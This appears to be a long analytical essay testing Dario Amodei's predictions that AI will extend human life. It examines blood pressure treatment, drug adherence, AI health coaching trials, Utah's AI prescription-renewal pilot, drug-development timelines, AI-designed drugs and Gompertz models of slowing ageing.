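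*The business case for quality* (Amico, Drye and colleagues, 2024) drew on trials in people with a systolic pressure of 140 to 159, in which treating 101 people for about four years prevented one death. Roughly 98 million Americans have uncontrolled hypertension. At that rate, controlling it in all of them would prevent about 240,000 deaths a year, or 8% of American deaths. By the Gompertz rule, this would add 0.9 years to life expectancy.

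That estimate is probably too high. The trial patients averaged 64 years old, while many of the 98 million are much younger or only slightly above the target. *Gaps in antihypertensive and statin treatments and benefits of optimisation*, which modelled patients in a British city, predicts that better drug treatment would prevent seven deaths from heart and vascular disease per 1,000 undertreated patients over five years. At that lower rate, complete control would prevent about 137,000 American deaths a year and add half a year to life expectancy.

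Estimates for other countries are similar. Pickersgill and colleagues modelled reducing salt in food and reaching 80% at each step of blood pressure care (diagnosis, treatment and control), which would bring 51% of people with high blood pressure under control. They estimated that reaching these targets by 2040 to 2050 would prevent 76 to 130 million deaths worldwide between 2022 and 2050, and that a 40-year-old would gain 0.63 to 1.1 years of life. For China, *Estimating the future burden of cardiovascular disease* predicted that full use of blood pressure and cholesterol drugs would prevent 450,000 to 850,000 cardiovascular deaths a year, about 4 to 8% of all deaths there. WHO attributes 16% of the world's deaths to high blood pressure, but it counts the harm from any systolic pressure above about 110 to 115, which is lower than doctors normally aim for.

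Ordinary improvement in blood pressure control would achieve much less than complete control. Amico and colleagues calculate that if every American health plan controlled blood pressure as well as the plan at the 90th percentile, about 280,000 fewer people would die over ten years. That would reduce deaths by under 1% and add about five weeks to life expectancy.

### Do people take new treatments once they exist?

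Amodei's fifth premise is that doctors and patients generally use a good drug once it exists. Evidence from vaccines, statins and weight-loss drugs only partly supports this.

COVID-19 vaccines are the best evidence that a treatment can reach much of the world quickly. Britain and the United States began vaccinating in December 2020, and by the end of 2021 about 58% of the world's people had received at least one dose. Watson and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* that the vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in that first year. But by then fewer than 10% of people in low-income countries had received a dose. Demand also fell when people needed repeat doses, and fewer than a quarter of American adults took the updated vaccine in the winter of 2024–25.

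Statins, the main cholesterol drugs, went on sale in 1987. In 1994 a Scandinavian trial in people with heart disease showed that a statin cut deaths over about five years from 11.5% to 8.2%. Many patients still stop taking them. Jackevicius, Mamdani and Tu followed 143,505 older people in Ontario who had started a statin, with the province's public insurance paying most of the cost. Two years later, only 40% of those who had recently had a heart attack or a similar emergency were still collecting their pills regularly, compared with 25% of those without known heart disease.

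Price explains only some of this. When an American insurer made heart drugs free for randomly chosen patients after a heart attack, the share who took them as prescribed rose from a baseline of 36% to 49%, depending on the drug, by only four to six percentage points.

The newest weight-loss drugs, known as GLP-1 drugs, imitate a gut hormone that reduces appetite, and their use has spread very fast. The United States approved semaglutide for weight loss in 2021, and in a late 2025 KFF poll, about one in eight American adults said they were taking a GLP-1 drug for weight, diabetes or another condition. Semaglutide also reduced deaths in a trial called SELECT, which enrolled 17,604 people with heart disease and excess weight but no diabetes. Within about three years, 4.3% of those on semaglutide died, compared with 5.2% of those on a placebo. If death rates stayed 19% lower for life, a 65-year-old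 would gain about a year and a half.

Most people don't stay on them long enough for that. Rodriguez and colleagues found that, of 125,474 American patients, 65% of those without diabetes and 47% of those with it stopped within a year. In another semaglutide trial, participants regained two-thirds of the lost weight within a year of stopping. The American list price was about $1,350 a month until late 2025, when the makers cut it to around $350 for people paying cash. Some insurers have stopped covering the drugs for weight loss.

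So Amodei's premise holds well for a treatment that people want and need only once or twice, in countries that can pay for it. It is much weaker for drugs that people must take for years, and people would probably have to take an anti-ageing drug for decades.

### Can AI change behaviour?

The doctors' newsletter Sensible Medicine published a post called *Why AI Will Have Limited Impact on Population Health*. Readers who agreed with it argued that people become ill because they smoke, eat badly and sit too much, that most of them already know this, and that AI "won't give them self discipline". *New Flash* (2025), a blog post about obesity, similarly argues that AI can personalize advice but people still have to follow it. Vitale and Shipton, in a paper described by Lab Manager, argue that AI diverts attention from more fundamental problems in health care and may make them worse.

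Randomised trials give this pessimism some support. *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (Mathioudakis et al., 2025) describes a trial of 368 overweight adults whose blood sugar was close to the diabetic range. The researchers referred half to human coaches and half to an app that chose personalised messages about food, exercise and weight. After 12 months, 31.7% of the app group and 31.9% of the coached group had met the target of modest weight loss or a small fall in blood sugar. More people started the programme with the app (93% against 83%), and more finished it (64% against 50%), according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025).

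The app therefore did about as well as human coaches, and could reach far more people. But the researchers referred every participant to one programme or the other, so the trial can't show how many would have met the target without a referral. EMJ's *AI Unsatisfying for Diabetes Prevention Coaching* reports that participants in a follow-up study still valued contact with a person.

The effect on length of life could be small even if the coaching works. In the original Diabetes Prevention Program trial, human coaching cut new cases of diabetes by 58% over about three years. After 21 years, the people who had received the coaching were no less likely to have died than those on a placebo. However, the researchers offered coaching to everyone when the first phase ended, which makes the comparison less clear.

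Simpler automated tools have had effects that range from useful to negligible:

- **Smoking.** In a British trial with 5,800 smokers, 10.7% of those who received encouraging text messages had quit after six months, compared with 4.9% of the others.
- **Exercise.** In a pooled analysis of 19 chatbot trials with 3,567 people, chatbots added about 735 steps a day. Most of the trials lasted only weeks or a few months.
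- **Taking medicine.** In a 12-week American trial, 411 people with poorly controlled blood pressure used a reminder app or did without. Those with the app reported taking their pills slightly more reliably, but systolic pressure fell by almost the same amount in both groups (10.6 and 10.1 mmHg).

All these programs were much simpler than the chatbots of 2026. A system that had detailed information about a patient, detected missed doses and discussed them with the patient might do better, but no trial appears to have followed people using one for several years.

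Medicine can often work without relying on willpower. One of the newsletter's readers objected that it is hopeless to expect a whole population to resist food, because people evolved to eat whenever it was available, but drugs can change appetite itself. In a semaglutide trial, people on the drug lost 15% of their weight in 68 weeks, while people who got a placebo and the same lifestyle advice lost 2.4%. Varenicline, a pill that reduces nicotine cravings, roughly doubles the share of smokers who quit.

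Taking a drug also depends on the patient's behaviour, but new drugs can make it easier. The drug inclisiran halves "bad" cholesterol with two injections a year, and patients have nothing to remember between them. Research AI could produce more treatments like this, and clinical AI could find the people who need them.

Figures from Kopec and colleagues give a rough ceiling on how much existing drugs could extend life. High blood pressure, excess weight and high cholesterol together shorten Canadians' life expectancy by about 3.7 years, with some double counting. Drugs that prevented half of that loss would add somewhat less than two years, and getting smokers to quit would add more.

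### Permission to prescribe

An AI needs legal authority to treat anyone on its own. In January 2026 Utah became the first American state to let an AI take part in renewing prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The AI, from the company Doctronic, covers about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions, excluding controlled substances, injections and drugs that need regular laboratory tests. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that doctors check its decisions for the first 250 patients, after which the system must pass uncertain cases to a doctor.

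In April the state medical board asked for the programme to be suspended, saying it "potentially places Utah citizens at risk". The state refused, according to Axios' *AI doctors without guardrails* (2026). At the time, doctors were still approving every renewal.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) gives arguments for and against letting the AI renew prescriptions. The AI sees which drugs a patient has collected but not necessarily recent test results or hospital notes, which matter most for the long-term conditions it handles. However, pharmacists and online doctors already renew prescriptions with little more information, and about 22% of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider. The memo also cites a widely repeated but weakly sourced estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines. If the estimate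 were right, preventing all of those deaths would add about five months to life expectancy, but easier renewals would prevent only some of them.

Liability is also unsettled. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The Utah office proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the cap for renewals. It also wanted to remove flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list and add a set of questions about bleeding before each renewal of a blood thinner.

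Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* points out that state laws assume that only people hold medical licences, and that pharmacies outside Utah can't be sure that an AI's renewal is valid. Utah waived the rules that would have blocked the programme, and the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it won't intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel have proposed licensing AI systems much as states license doctors.

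Inexpensive AI doesn't remove these limits by itself, but it can weaken the case for them. A system that made fewer mistakes than doctors in large trials would be harder to ban and easier to insure.

### Staff, money and supplies

**Staff and equipment.** About half of Americans with a positive stool test for bowel cancer don't complete the follow-up within six months, according to the New York Academy of Sciences' *ai that actually saves lives*. If they all agreed to a colonoscopy, hospitals would need more specialists and equipment. The problem is larger for surgery. A Lancet commission estimated in 2015 that the world needed 143 million more operations a year. AI can free staff time, as it did for the radiologists in the Swedish mammography trial, but it can't add operating theatres. Capable surgical robots would ease this limit, but they would cost money to build and maintain.

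**Payment.** AI makes advice cheaper, but better diagnosis leads to more tests, drugs and operations. An AI could make consultations almost free without lowering the price of a weight-loss drug. Axios reports that PitchBook, a financial data company, projects that AI will add $5.9 trillion to American medical costs by the late 2030s. Baily and Kane (2025), in *AI in the Health Care Sector*, point out that hospitals may not buy a tool that brings in no revenue, and that American doctors and hospitals have a lot of control over how they work. Baily and Kane expect savings to take longer than the five years that some economists had forecast.

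**Treatment in poor countries.** WHO reports that all five main types of blood pressure drug are generally available in 93% of high-income countries but only 28% of low-income ones. AI could make up for scarce medical expertise there, but somebody still has to buy the pills and deliver them every month. Fairly simple care can work well when the health system supports it, as in Bangladesh, which built hypertension treatment into its basic health services. Between 2020 and 2025, the blood pressure control rate in participating areas rose from 18% to 58%.

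## How fast AI could bring new treatments into use

A drug invented by AI must pass tests in people before it can save lives, and those tests take up most of the time between the idea for a drug and its arrival in pharmacies. AI can speed up the thinking behind a drug much more than the testing. It would probably produce many more new drugs, but each would arrive only a few years sooner unless trials also change.

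### The path of a new drug

Researchers start with a target, usually a protein that they believe helps to cause a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that changes what the target does, then modify the molecule until it is potent and can reach the right part of the body. Researchers test it in cells and animals. In Phase I trials, a few dozen people take the drug to check its safety and find a dose. In Phase II trials, a few hundred patients take it to see whether it works. Phase III trials compare it with a placebo or the usual treatment in a larger group, often a thousand or more. A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then reviews the results.

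*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates how long each step takes, what it costs and how many drugs pass it. Its figures start once chemists have a molecule to work on, so the first row of the table comes from a 2010 model by Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly.

| Step | Years until the next step | Direct cost | Share that pass | Mostly |
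|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a molecule that acts on the target | 2.5 | – | – | Thinking |
| Improving it, and testing in cells and animals | 2.6 | $12 million | 68% | Both |
| Phase I | 1.4 | $7 million | 60% | Waiting |
| Phase II | 2.3 | $21 million | 36% | Waiting |
| Phase III | 2.2 | $89 million | 66% | Waiting |
| FDA review | 1.4 | $3 million | 88% | Waiting |

The whole path takes about 12 years. Of 100 molecules that enter the second step, 68 reach Phase I, 41 reach Phase II, 15 reach Phase III and eight or nine reach patients. "Waiting" covers everything that depends on other people or on the human body, such as recruiting patients and seeing whether they get better.

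A successful drug costs about $173 million to develop, including studies after approval. Adding the cost of failed drugs raises this to $516 million, and adding the return investors could have earned elsewhere raises it to $879 million. Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025) used a different method in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* and estimated a median of $708 million and a mean of $1.31 billion. The mean is higher because a few drugs are extremely expensive.

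More recent data show lower success rates and longer development times. Sertkaya estimated that about 12.5% of drugs that enter Phase I reach the market, but *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) found a rate of 6.7% for 2014–23, down from 10.4% in a study published in 2014. The time from the start of human trials to approval rose from 8.9 years in 2024 to 10 years in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Recruiting patients for a trial took 16.3 months, up from 14.9.

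### The bottleneck formula

Suppose a project needs T years of thinking and W years of waiting, and AI does the thinking s times as fast. Then

new duration = W + T/s

speed-up = (T + W) / (W + T/s)

In the table, about 4 of the 12 years are spent thinking. If AI does that part ten times as fast, the path takes 8 + 0.4 = 8.4 years, which is about 1.4 times as fast overall. Even if AI did it instantly, the path would still take eight years. Amodei suggests a drug that works very well could take about a year from start to finish, which would also require removing nearly all of the eight years of waiting.

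AI can also remove some of the waiting. Companies lose months between trials while they make decisions and prepare the next study, and the gaps grew by three months in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). AI could plan the next trial while the last one is running and draft the application to the regulator. Saving a year and a half this way would shorten the path to about seven years.

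### More drugs at once, and fewer failures

The length of the path determines when the first AI-designed drugs arrive. How many arrive each year after that depends on two other quantities:

new drugs a year = candidates started a year × share that succeed

AI could bring more new drugs into use by raising the success rate of clinical trials. If every drug that entered Phase I succeeded, the same number of candidates would produce eight times as many approved drugs. Phase II has the most room for improvement. Doubling its pass rate from 36% to 72% would double the number of new drugs and cut the direct cost per new drug, including the cost of failures, by nearly 30%.

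Starting more candidates also raises the chance that at least one treatment for a given disease works. If 30 independent attempts each have an 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 93%. But attempts are often based on the same mistaken idea. Between 2002 and 2012, companies tested 244 drugs for Alzheimer's disease and regulators approved one. Many of the failed drugs targeted the same protein, beta-amyloid, so trying more of them at once would have helped little.

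Money and trial patients also limit the number of drug candidates. Companies launched 79 new drugs worldwide in 2025. Launching ten times as many would cost more than $1 trillion a year at Mulcahy's mean cost per drug, and would need about ten times as many patients when recruitment is already slow. BioSpace's *Pharma Pipeline Stalls for First Time in Decades* reports that the number of drugs in development fell in 2026. The rate at which large companies create new candidates fell by 32% over five years while their research spending rose by 45%, according to the data company Norstella.

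### Are trials slow because drugs barely work?

The statistics support Amodei's claim that trials are slow largely because most drugs have small benefits. Let r be the death rate of patients on the drug divided by the death rate of those without it. A trial with two equal groups has an 80% chance of detecting the benefit once the total number of deaths reaches about

31 / (ln r)²

The table applies this to 10,000 people whose death rate without the drug is 1.5% a year, roughly that of Americans in their mid-sixties.

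| Cut in death rate | Deaths needed | Time for 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,800 | 20 years |
| 20% | 630 | 5 years |
| 50% | 65 | 7 months |
| 80% | 12 | under 2 months |

A trial of a drug five times as effective needs about one-fortieth as many deaths to show that the drug works. *Phase 3 Trial Costs Estimated at $19M, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2018) reports that costs differed more than 100-fold between trials and were higher where researchers needed more patients to detect a benefit.

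A very effective drug can be approved quickly, as the leukaemia drug imatinib was. In its first trial, white blood cell counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients who took an adequate dose. The FDA approved it in May 2001, less than three years after the first patient took it, compared with about seven years for a typical drug.

The COVID-19 vaccines are the most favourable case for speed. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on January 11, 2020, and Moderna and US government scientists settled on a vaccine design two days later. The first volunteer received a dose on March 16. Pfizer and BioNTech's final trial had about 43,500 participants and needed only 170 cases of illness, eight of them in the vaccinated group. The United States authorised that vaccine for emergency use on December 11. Designing the Moderna vaccine took two days of an 11-month effort, so a superhuman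 designer could have saved almost no time.

Unusual conditions made the other 11 months possible. Scientists had worked on mRNA and related coronaviruses for years, governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and companies overlapped their trial phases. The virus was also so common that the trials recorded enough cases within months. Amodei thinks approval should have taken about two months. If he is counting from the first volunteer's dose, regulators would have had to decide in mid-May, when Moderna had antibody results from a few dozen people and no evidence that the vaccine prevented illness.

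Trials of most treatments that prevent death take longer, even when the treatment works well, because few participants have the outcome that researchers need to count. Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who campaigns for faster trials, argues in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that Amodei confuses a drug's chance of success with the speed of its trial. Her example is osteoporosis, the thinning of bones with age. Because tests in rats reliably predict which osteoporosis drugs will work, 84% of Phase III trials succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. But fractures are rare, so these trials need 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

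The osteoporosis drug denosumab cut new spinal fractures by 68% in a three-year trial of 7,868 women. But only 1.2% of the women on a placebo broke a hip, so the trial needed thousands of women to measure the drug's effect on hip fractures, the most dangerous kind.

Showing that a drug lengthens life by preventing heart disease deaths is even harder. If heart disease caused a fifth of deaths among 50-year-olds, a new pill that halved those deaths would cut their overall death rate by 10%. At a death rate of 0.4% a year, a trial of 10,000 people would need about 75 years to show that the drug lengthened life. A trial of 100,000 people would need seven or eight years.

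The table also assumes that a drug works fully from the first day. A drug that stopped tumours from forming would not visibly reduce deaths for years, because the people who die of cancer early in a trial already had it when the trial began. Trials also need enough people and time to detect side effects. If none of 100 patients has a serious side effect, the true risk could still be as high as about 3%. That risk is acceptable for people with an untreatable cancer, but not for healthy people who would take a pill for decades. Ruling out a risk of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 people, and harms that develop slowly take longer to appear however many people join.

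Amodei is therefore largely right about severe diseases that kill quickly, for which a very good drug could get through trials in two or three years. He is much less right about prevention, which would have to provide most of the gain in life expectancy.

### Would ten times the discoveries mean ten times the progress?

Amodei's case for a tenfold increase in the rate of discovery is plausible, since the obstacles he describes are mostly failures to see connections. His claim that most of the rest of medicine follows from these discoveries is weaker. He counts DNA sequencing as a major discovery, and the cost of reading a human genome has fallen from about $100 million in 2001 to well under $1,000, but drug development did not become cheaper. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* reports that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of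 research spending has fallen about 80-fold since 1950, after inflation. Some of this decline reflects stricter safety rules and competition from good existing drugs.

Discoveries also take a long time to reach patients. Scientists showed in 2012 that CRISPR could cut DNA at a chosen place, but regulators didn't approve the first CRISPR treatment, for inherited blood disorders, until late 2023. Even if development took only 8.4 years, only drugs started in the first year and a half after powerful AI arrived would be on sale within ten years. A century of discoveries could arrive in a decade, as Amodei predicts, but most of the treatments would come in the following decade.

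### AI-designed drugs in late 2026

No drug that AI discovered or designed has full FDA approval, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. In a Phase III trial, 36.5% of patients taking it had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% of those on an existing pill of the same type (Stein Gold, *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*, 2026). The FDA should decide in mid-March 2027 (pharmaphorum, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026). People disagree about whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug, because Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations (AIAIAI.FYI, *AI drug pipeline tracker*, 2026). Psoriasis is rarely fatal, so the drug would add little to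 life expectancy.

Rentosertib is a clearer example. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The drug is being tested for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that typically kills within three to five years of diagnosis. In a Phase II trial with 71 patients in China, the 18 who took the highest daily dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while the 17 on a placebo lost 20. The groups were small, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had treated the first patient in a Phase III trial.

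The drug's history fits the bottleneck formula, since AI made the early part faster but the trials were no quicker than usual. Insilico took about 18 months to go from choosing the target to having a molecule ready for safety tests, and about 30 months to reach the first Phase I trial. That trial began in early 2022, and the first Phase III patient received the drug about four and a half years later, compared with a little over three and a half years in Sertkaya's figures.

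The record for AI-designed drugs as a group looks similar. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, a 2024 analysis from the Boston Consulting Group, found that 80 to 90% passed Phase I, far above the usual rate, and about 40% passed Phase II, about the usual rate. Only about ten had finished Phase II, so the true Phase II rate could be between about 12% and 74%. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of AI-assisted drugs from small companies passed Phase I, well above the rate for similar companies' other drugs, but that Phase II results were about the same. Too few have finished Phase III to judge their success there.

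A drug passes Phase I if the molecule behaves well in the body, and AI is good at designing such molecules. It passes Phase II only if changing the target helps patients, which depends on whether researchers have understood the disease. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* (2026) cites work by Bender and colleagues, who argue that most AI programmes have also chosen well-known targets, where safety problems are less likely. So part of the Phase I advantage may come from the choice of target. If the advantage is real and success rates in the later phases stay the same, the share of drugs that succeed rises from about 12.5% to 18%, or 1.4 times as many.

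Some AI-linked drugs have failed. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS did not get past an early trial. The software company Schrödinger stopped testing a cancer drug in August 2025 after the treatment killed two patients, according to IntuitionLabs.

Laboratory results have improved much faster than trial results. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo designed new proteins that attached to seven of eight chosen targets, and 88% of its designs for one viral protein attached. In 2025 Chai Discovery reported that about 16% of the antibodies its AI designed from scratch attached to their targets, compared with fewer than 0.1% for earlier methods. Isomorphic Labs' newest system solved 50% of a very hard test of how drug molecules fit into proteins, compared with 23% for AlphaFold 3, according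 to Dubach (2026). These systems can remove years of trial and error from early drug development. But a drug has to do more than attach to a protein, and none of these results shows whether the chosen protein was the right one to target.

### Ways to make trials faster

A surrogate endpoint is a quick measurement, such as cholesterol or tumour size, that researchers use in place of a slow outcome such as death. The FDA approved inclisiran, a twice-yearly cholesterol injection, based on cholesterol readings years before the trials of its effect on heart attacks were due to finish. Surrogates also attract investment. Teslo describes a 2015 study which found that the FDA accepted surrogates for 92% of approvals in blood cancers and about half of those in solid tumours, and that blood cancers attracted 112% more private research spending.

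A drug can improve the measurement and still harm the patient. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors flecainide and a similar drug to suppress irregular heartbeats, which predicted sudden death. When researchers compared the drugs with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died within about ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo. Drugs also commonly improve the measurement without being shown to help patients. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early, mostly on the basis of surrogate measurements. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown that 43% of them helped patients live longer or better. In November 2026 a trial showed that the lung cancer drug ivonescimab delayed tumour growth, but it is still uncertain whether patients live longer (Gardner 2026, *Summit shares rebound with frontline lung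 cancer data*).

AI could find better surrogates by analysing many old trials together, but regulators would still need proof from trials that measured both the surrogate and the real outcome. Researchers spent 12 years getting bone density accepted as a surrogate for fractures. Teslo blames the delay more on scattered data, weak funding and an opaque approval process than on the science.

If a computer could predict how drugs would affect people, companies could drop the ones that would fail before any trial. Current predictions are useful but far from that accurate. According to *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*, one model scored 0.847 at predicting Phase III results, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only 0.620 for Phase II. Most drugs fail in Phase II, so better prediction would help most there. Since 2022, American law has allowed companies to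 replace animal tests with computer models and tissue grown on chips, which could save part of the 2.6 years before human trials.

The accuracy of a simulation is limited by the data used to build it. Most AI systems for drug development have learned mainly from data on cells and animals, and Teslo argues that they will need far more data from people, which only trials can supply. Superhuman AI would learn more from each trial than scientists do now, and might need fewer trials. But the first good simulation of a disease such as Alzheimer's will probably require several more rounds of experiments in patients.

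**Regulatory reform.** In Australia, an ethics committee can approve most early trials without a separate review by the national regulator. Industry leaders told Teslo that trials there start about twice as fast as in the United States. She wants the FDA to adopt a similar system for Phase I. That would help AI learn from human data sooner, but Phase I takes only about 1.4 of the 12 years.

Simplifying the large trials would save more time. In March 2020, British researchers started RECOVERY, a trial of COVID-19 treatments that ran in ordinary hospitals with very little paperwork. Within about 100 days, it showed that the cheap steroid dexamethasone cut deaths among hospital patients from 25.7% to 22.9%. The trial could detect this modest benefit so quickly because it had thousands of patients, and about a quarter of them died within a month. Health systems could run trials this way for heart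 attacks, strokes and pneumonia, which also kill many people quickly. For slower diseases, researchers would still have to wait for the disease to progress.

### When cancer and heart disease could be largely cured

A first attempt at a cure will often fail, and researchers learn why only from patients. Suppose the first two generations of a treatment fail in Phase II and the third succeeds. Adding up the steps gives these times:

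| | One successful drug | Two failures, then success |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 12 years | 29 years |
| Thinking ten times as fast | 8.4 years | 18 years |
| Thinking ten times as fast, waiting halved | 4.4 years | 10 years |

If research AI arrived in 2028, the treatment would reach patients in about 2046 under today's trial rules, or 2038 if reforms halved the waiting time. Trying many approaches at once could save a generation or two. Cancer would probably take longer, because it is hundreds of diseases and tumours evolve resistance. In Sertkaya's figures, cancer drugs take about a year longer than average to develop and succeed half as often. Heart disease should be easier, because scientists know its main causes and can use cholesterol and blood pressure as surrogate outcomes in trials.

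Amodei expects cancer deaths to fall by 95% or more and notes that the death rate has been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace, the rate would fall by 87% in a century and take almost 150 years to fall by 95%. Some of the past decline came from people giving up smoking, which faster research can't repeat. Compressing a century of this trend into ten years would fall somewhat short of the prediction, though it would still be an extraordinary achievement.

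If new treatments cut deaths from cancer, heart disease and stroke by 80%, US life expectancy would rise by four to five years, based on the Gompertz rule and the Japanese tables. Curing all three completely would add about six years. The gain could plausibly arrive 10 to 20 years after research AI does, and later for people who don't take the drugs or can't get them. The gain could be larger if the same research also cured dementia, lung disease and diabetes, since each further cure adds more than the last.

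## Slowing ageing itself

Curing cancer, heart disease and stroke would add only about six years to life expectancy, because the people saved would go on ageing and die of something else. Ageing raises the risk of nearly every fatal disease, so slowing it is the only one of the five routes that could bring average lifespans near 150. Drugs have lengthened the lives of mice by a quarter or more, but no trial has shown that any treatment slows ageing in people.

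### Slope and level

The Gompertz formula, a × exp(b × x), gives the risk of death at age x. Halving the level a would postpone deaths by only about 7.7 years, because the risk would still double as quickly with age. Slowing ageing would lower the slope b, and the benefit would grow with each year of age.

The most common age at death shows the difference. Each year the death rate grows by a fraction b, while the group of survivors shrinks by a fraction equal to the death rate. The number of deaths therefore peaks at the age M at which the death rate equals b:

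a × exp(b × M) = b, so M = ln(b/a) / b

Take b = 0.09 and M = 87, which is roughly right for a rich country today. Then a is 0.0000358. If a treatment halved b from birth and left a unchanged, the most common age at death would be

ln(0.045 / 0.0000358) / 0.045 = 159

If the treatment started at 50, when the death rate is already 0.32%, the rate would rise half as fast from there:

50 + ln(0.045 / 0.0032) / 0.045 = 109

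| Age when b halves | Most common age at death | Average age at death, untreated | Average age at death, treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth | 159 | 81 | 146 |
| 30 | 129 | 81 | 117 |
| 50 | 109 | 82 | 101 |
| 70 | 89 | 86 | 92 |

The averages cover people still alive at the starting age. They leave out most deaths from accidents and violence. Including these would take about five years off the top row if people kept a young adult's risk for life. Lowering *a* alone would move the most common age at death to 159 only if it cut death rates by 99.8%. Halving *b* would also move it to 159, but only for people who start treatment very young. Someone who starts at 70 gains about six years.

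A treatment could also reverse ageing. If it gave a 70-year-old the body of a 50-year-old, that person's risk of dying would drop to a 50-year-old's and then climb at the usual speed, adding 20 years of life. To reach 150, the person would need the treatment repeatedly.

Medicine has so far hardly changed the slope, meaning how fast death rates rise with age. The commentary *Deciphering death* describes a comparison of India in 1900, Mexico in 1940, Sweden in 1949 and the United States at three dates. Death rates earlier in life differed greatly, but after 40 they doubled about every eight years in every case. Many treatments that lengthen animals' lives also seem to lower death rates without changing the slope. Fruit flies on a restricted diet have lower death rates at every age but the same slope, and flies that switch diets soon have the same death rates as flies that were always on the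 new diet. De Magalhães, Thompson and colleagues (2018), in *A Reassessment of Genes Modulating Aging in Mice*, re-examined 30 genetic changes that other researchers had reported to lengthen mouse lives. They found evidence of a lower slope for only two, although small experiments can easily miss a change in slope.

A lower slope may not mean better health. Zhang and Gems (2026), *Slowed Gompertzian ageing in long-lived C. elegans results from expansion of decrepitude*, tracked health and deaths in a tiny worm that biologists often use to study ageing. When a treatment lowered the slope, the longer-lived worms spent more time decrepit. Reductions in the level corresponded better to longer healthy life. If people responded the same way, some of the extra decades in the table would be years of frailty.

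### What goes wrong in ageing cells

Biologists commonly describe ageing through twelve "hallmarks", which Kushner, Pandey and Kohli (2025) review in *Biomarker Integration and Biosensor Technologies Enabling AI-Driven Insights into Biological Aging*. DNA collects damage, and the caps that protect the ends of chromosomes wear down. Cells get worse at clearing misfolded proteins and recycling worn parts. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, work less well. Stem cells run out, so tissues repair themselves more slowly. The immune system causes constant low-level inflammation. Epigenetic marks, the chemical tags that control which genes a cell uses, drift from their youthful pattern.

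Researchers disagree about whether a few treatable causes lie behind this list. In *Escape Velocity* (2004), the biologist Aubrey de Grey, the best-known optimist, sorted the damage into seven types, such as lost cells, mutations in mitochondria and junk that builds up inside and between cells, and argued that researchers could develop a repair for each. The Harvard geneticist David Sinclair proposes an even simpler cause, attributing ageing largely to a "loss of epigenetic information, not irreversible damage" (quoted in Tomorrow's World Today). If he is right, restoring that information might reverse much of ageing at once.

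Some evidence from mice also points to a shared mechanism. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* (Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller, 2026) describes ten kinds of long-lived mice, including mutants, mice on a restricted diet and mice on four drugs. The mutations, diet and drugs act on different targets, but the mice share about a dozen changes in their fat, muscle, liver and brain. Austad and colleagues suspect that they all flip the same switch from normal to slow ageing. Nobody has found the switch, and nearly all of this evidence comes from one laboratory and one stock of mice.

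Other findings suggest that ageing has many separate causes. The treatments change the activity of largely different genes, and a survey of proteins in these mice found none that changed in all of them. Evolutionary theory also gives a reason to expect many causes, because natural selection does little to remove genes that do harm only late in life. A species can therefore accumulate many unrelated defects that appear at about the same age. AI might need to find only one good treatment if ageing has one main cause, but it would need dozens if there are dozens of causes. Treating only a few of them would extend life only until the remaining ones caused death.

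### Drugs and diets that lengthen animals' lives

Other laboratories have failed to reproduce many claims of longer life in mice. The US National Institute on Aging therefore funds the Interventions Testing Program, which gives each drug to genetically varied mice of both sexes at three sites and publishes every result. The programme has tested 62 drugs, according to *Dynamics of genetic and somatic trade-offs in ageing and mortality*. Austad and colleagues count 14 drugs or combinations that significantly lengthened life in at least one sex, nine of them only in males.

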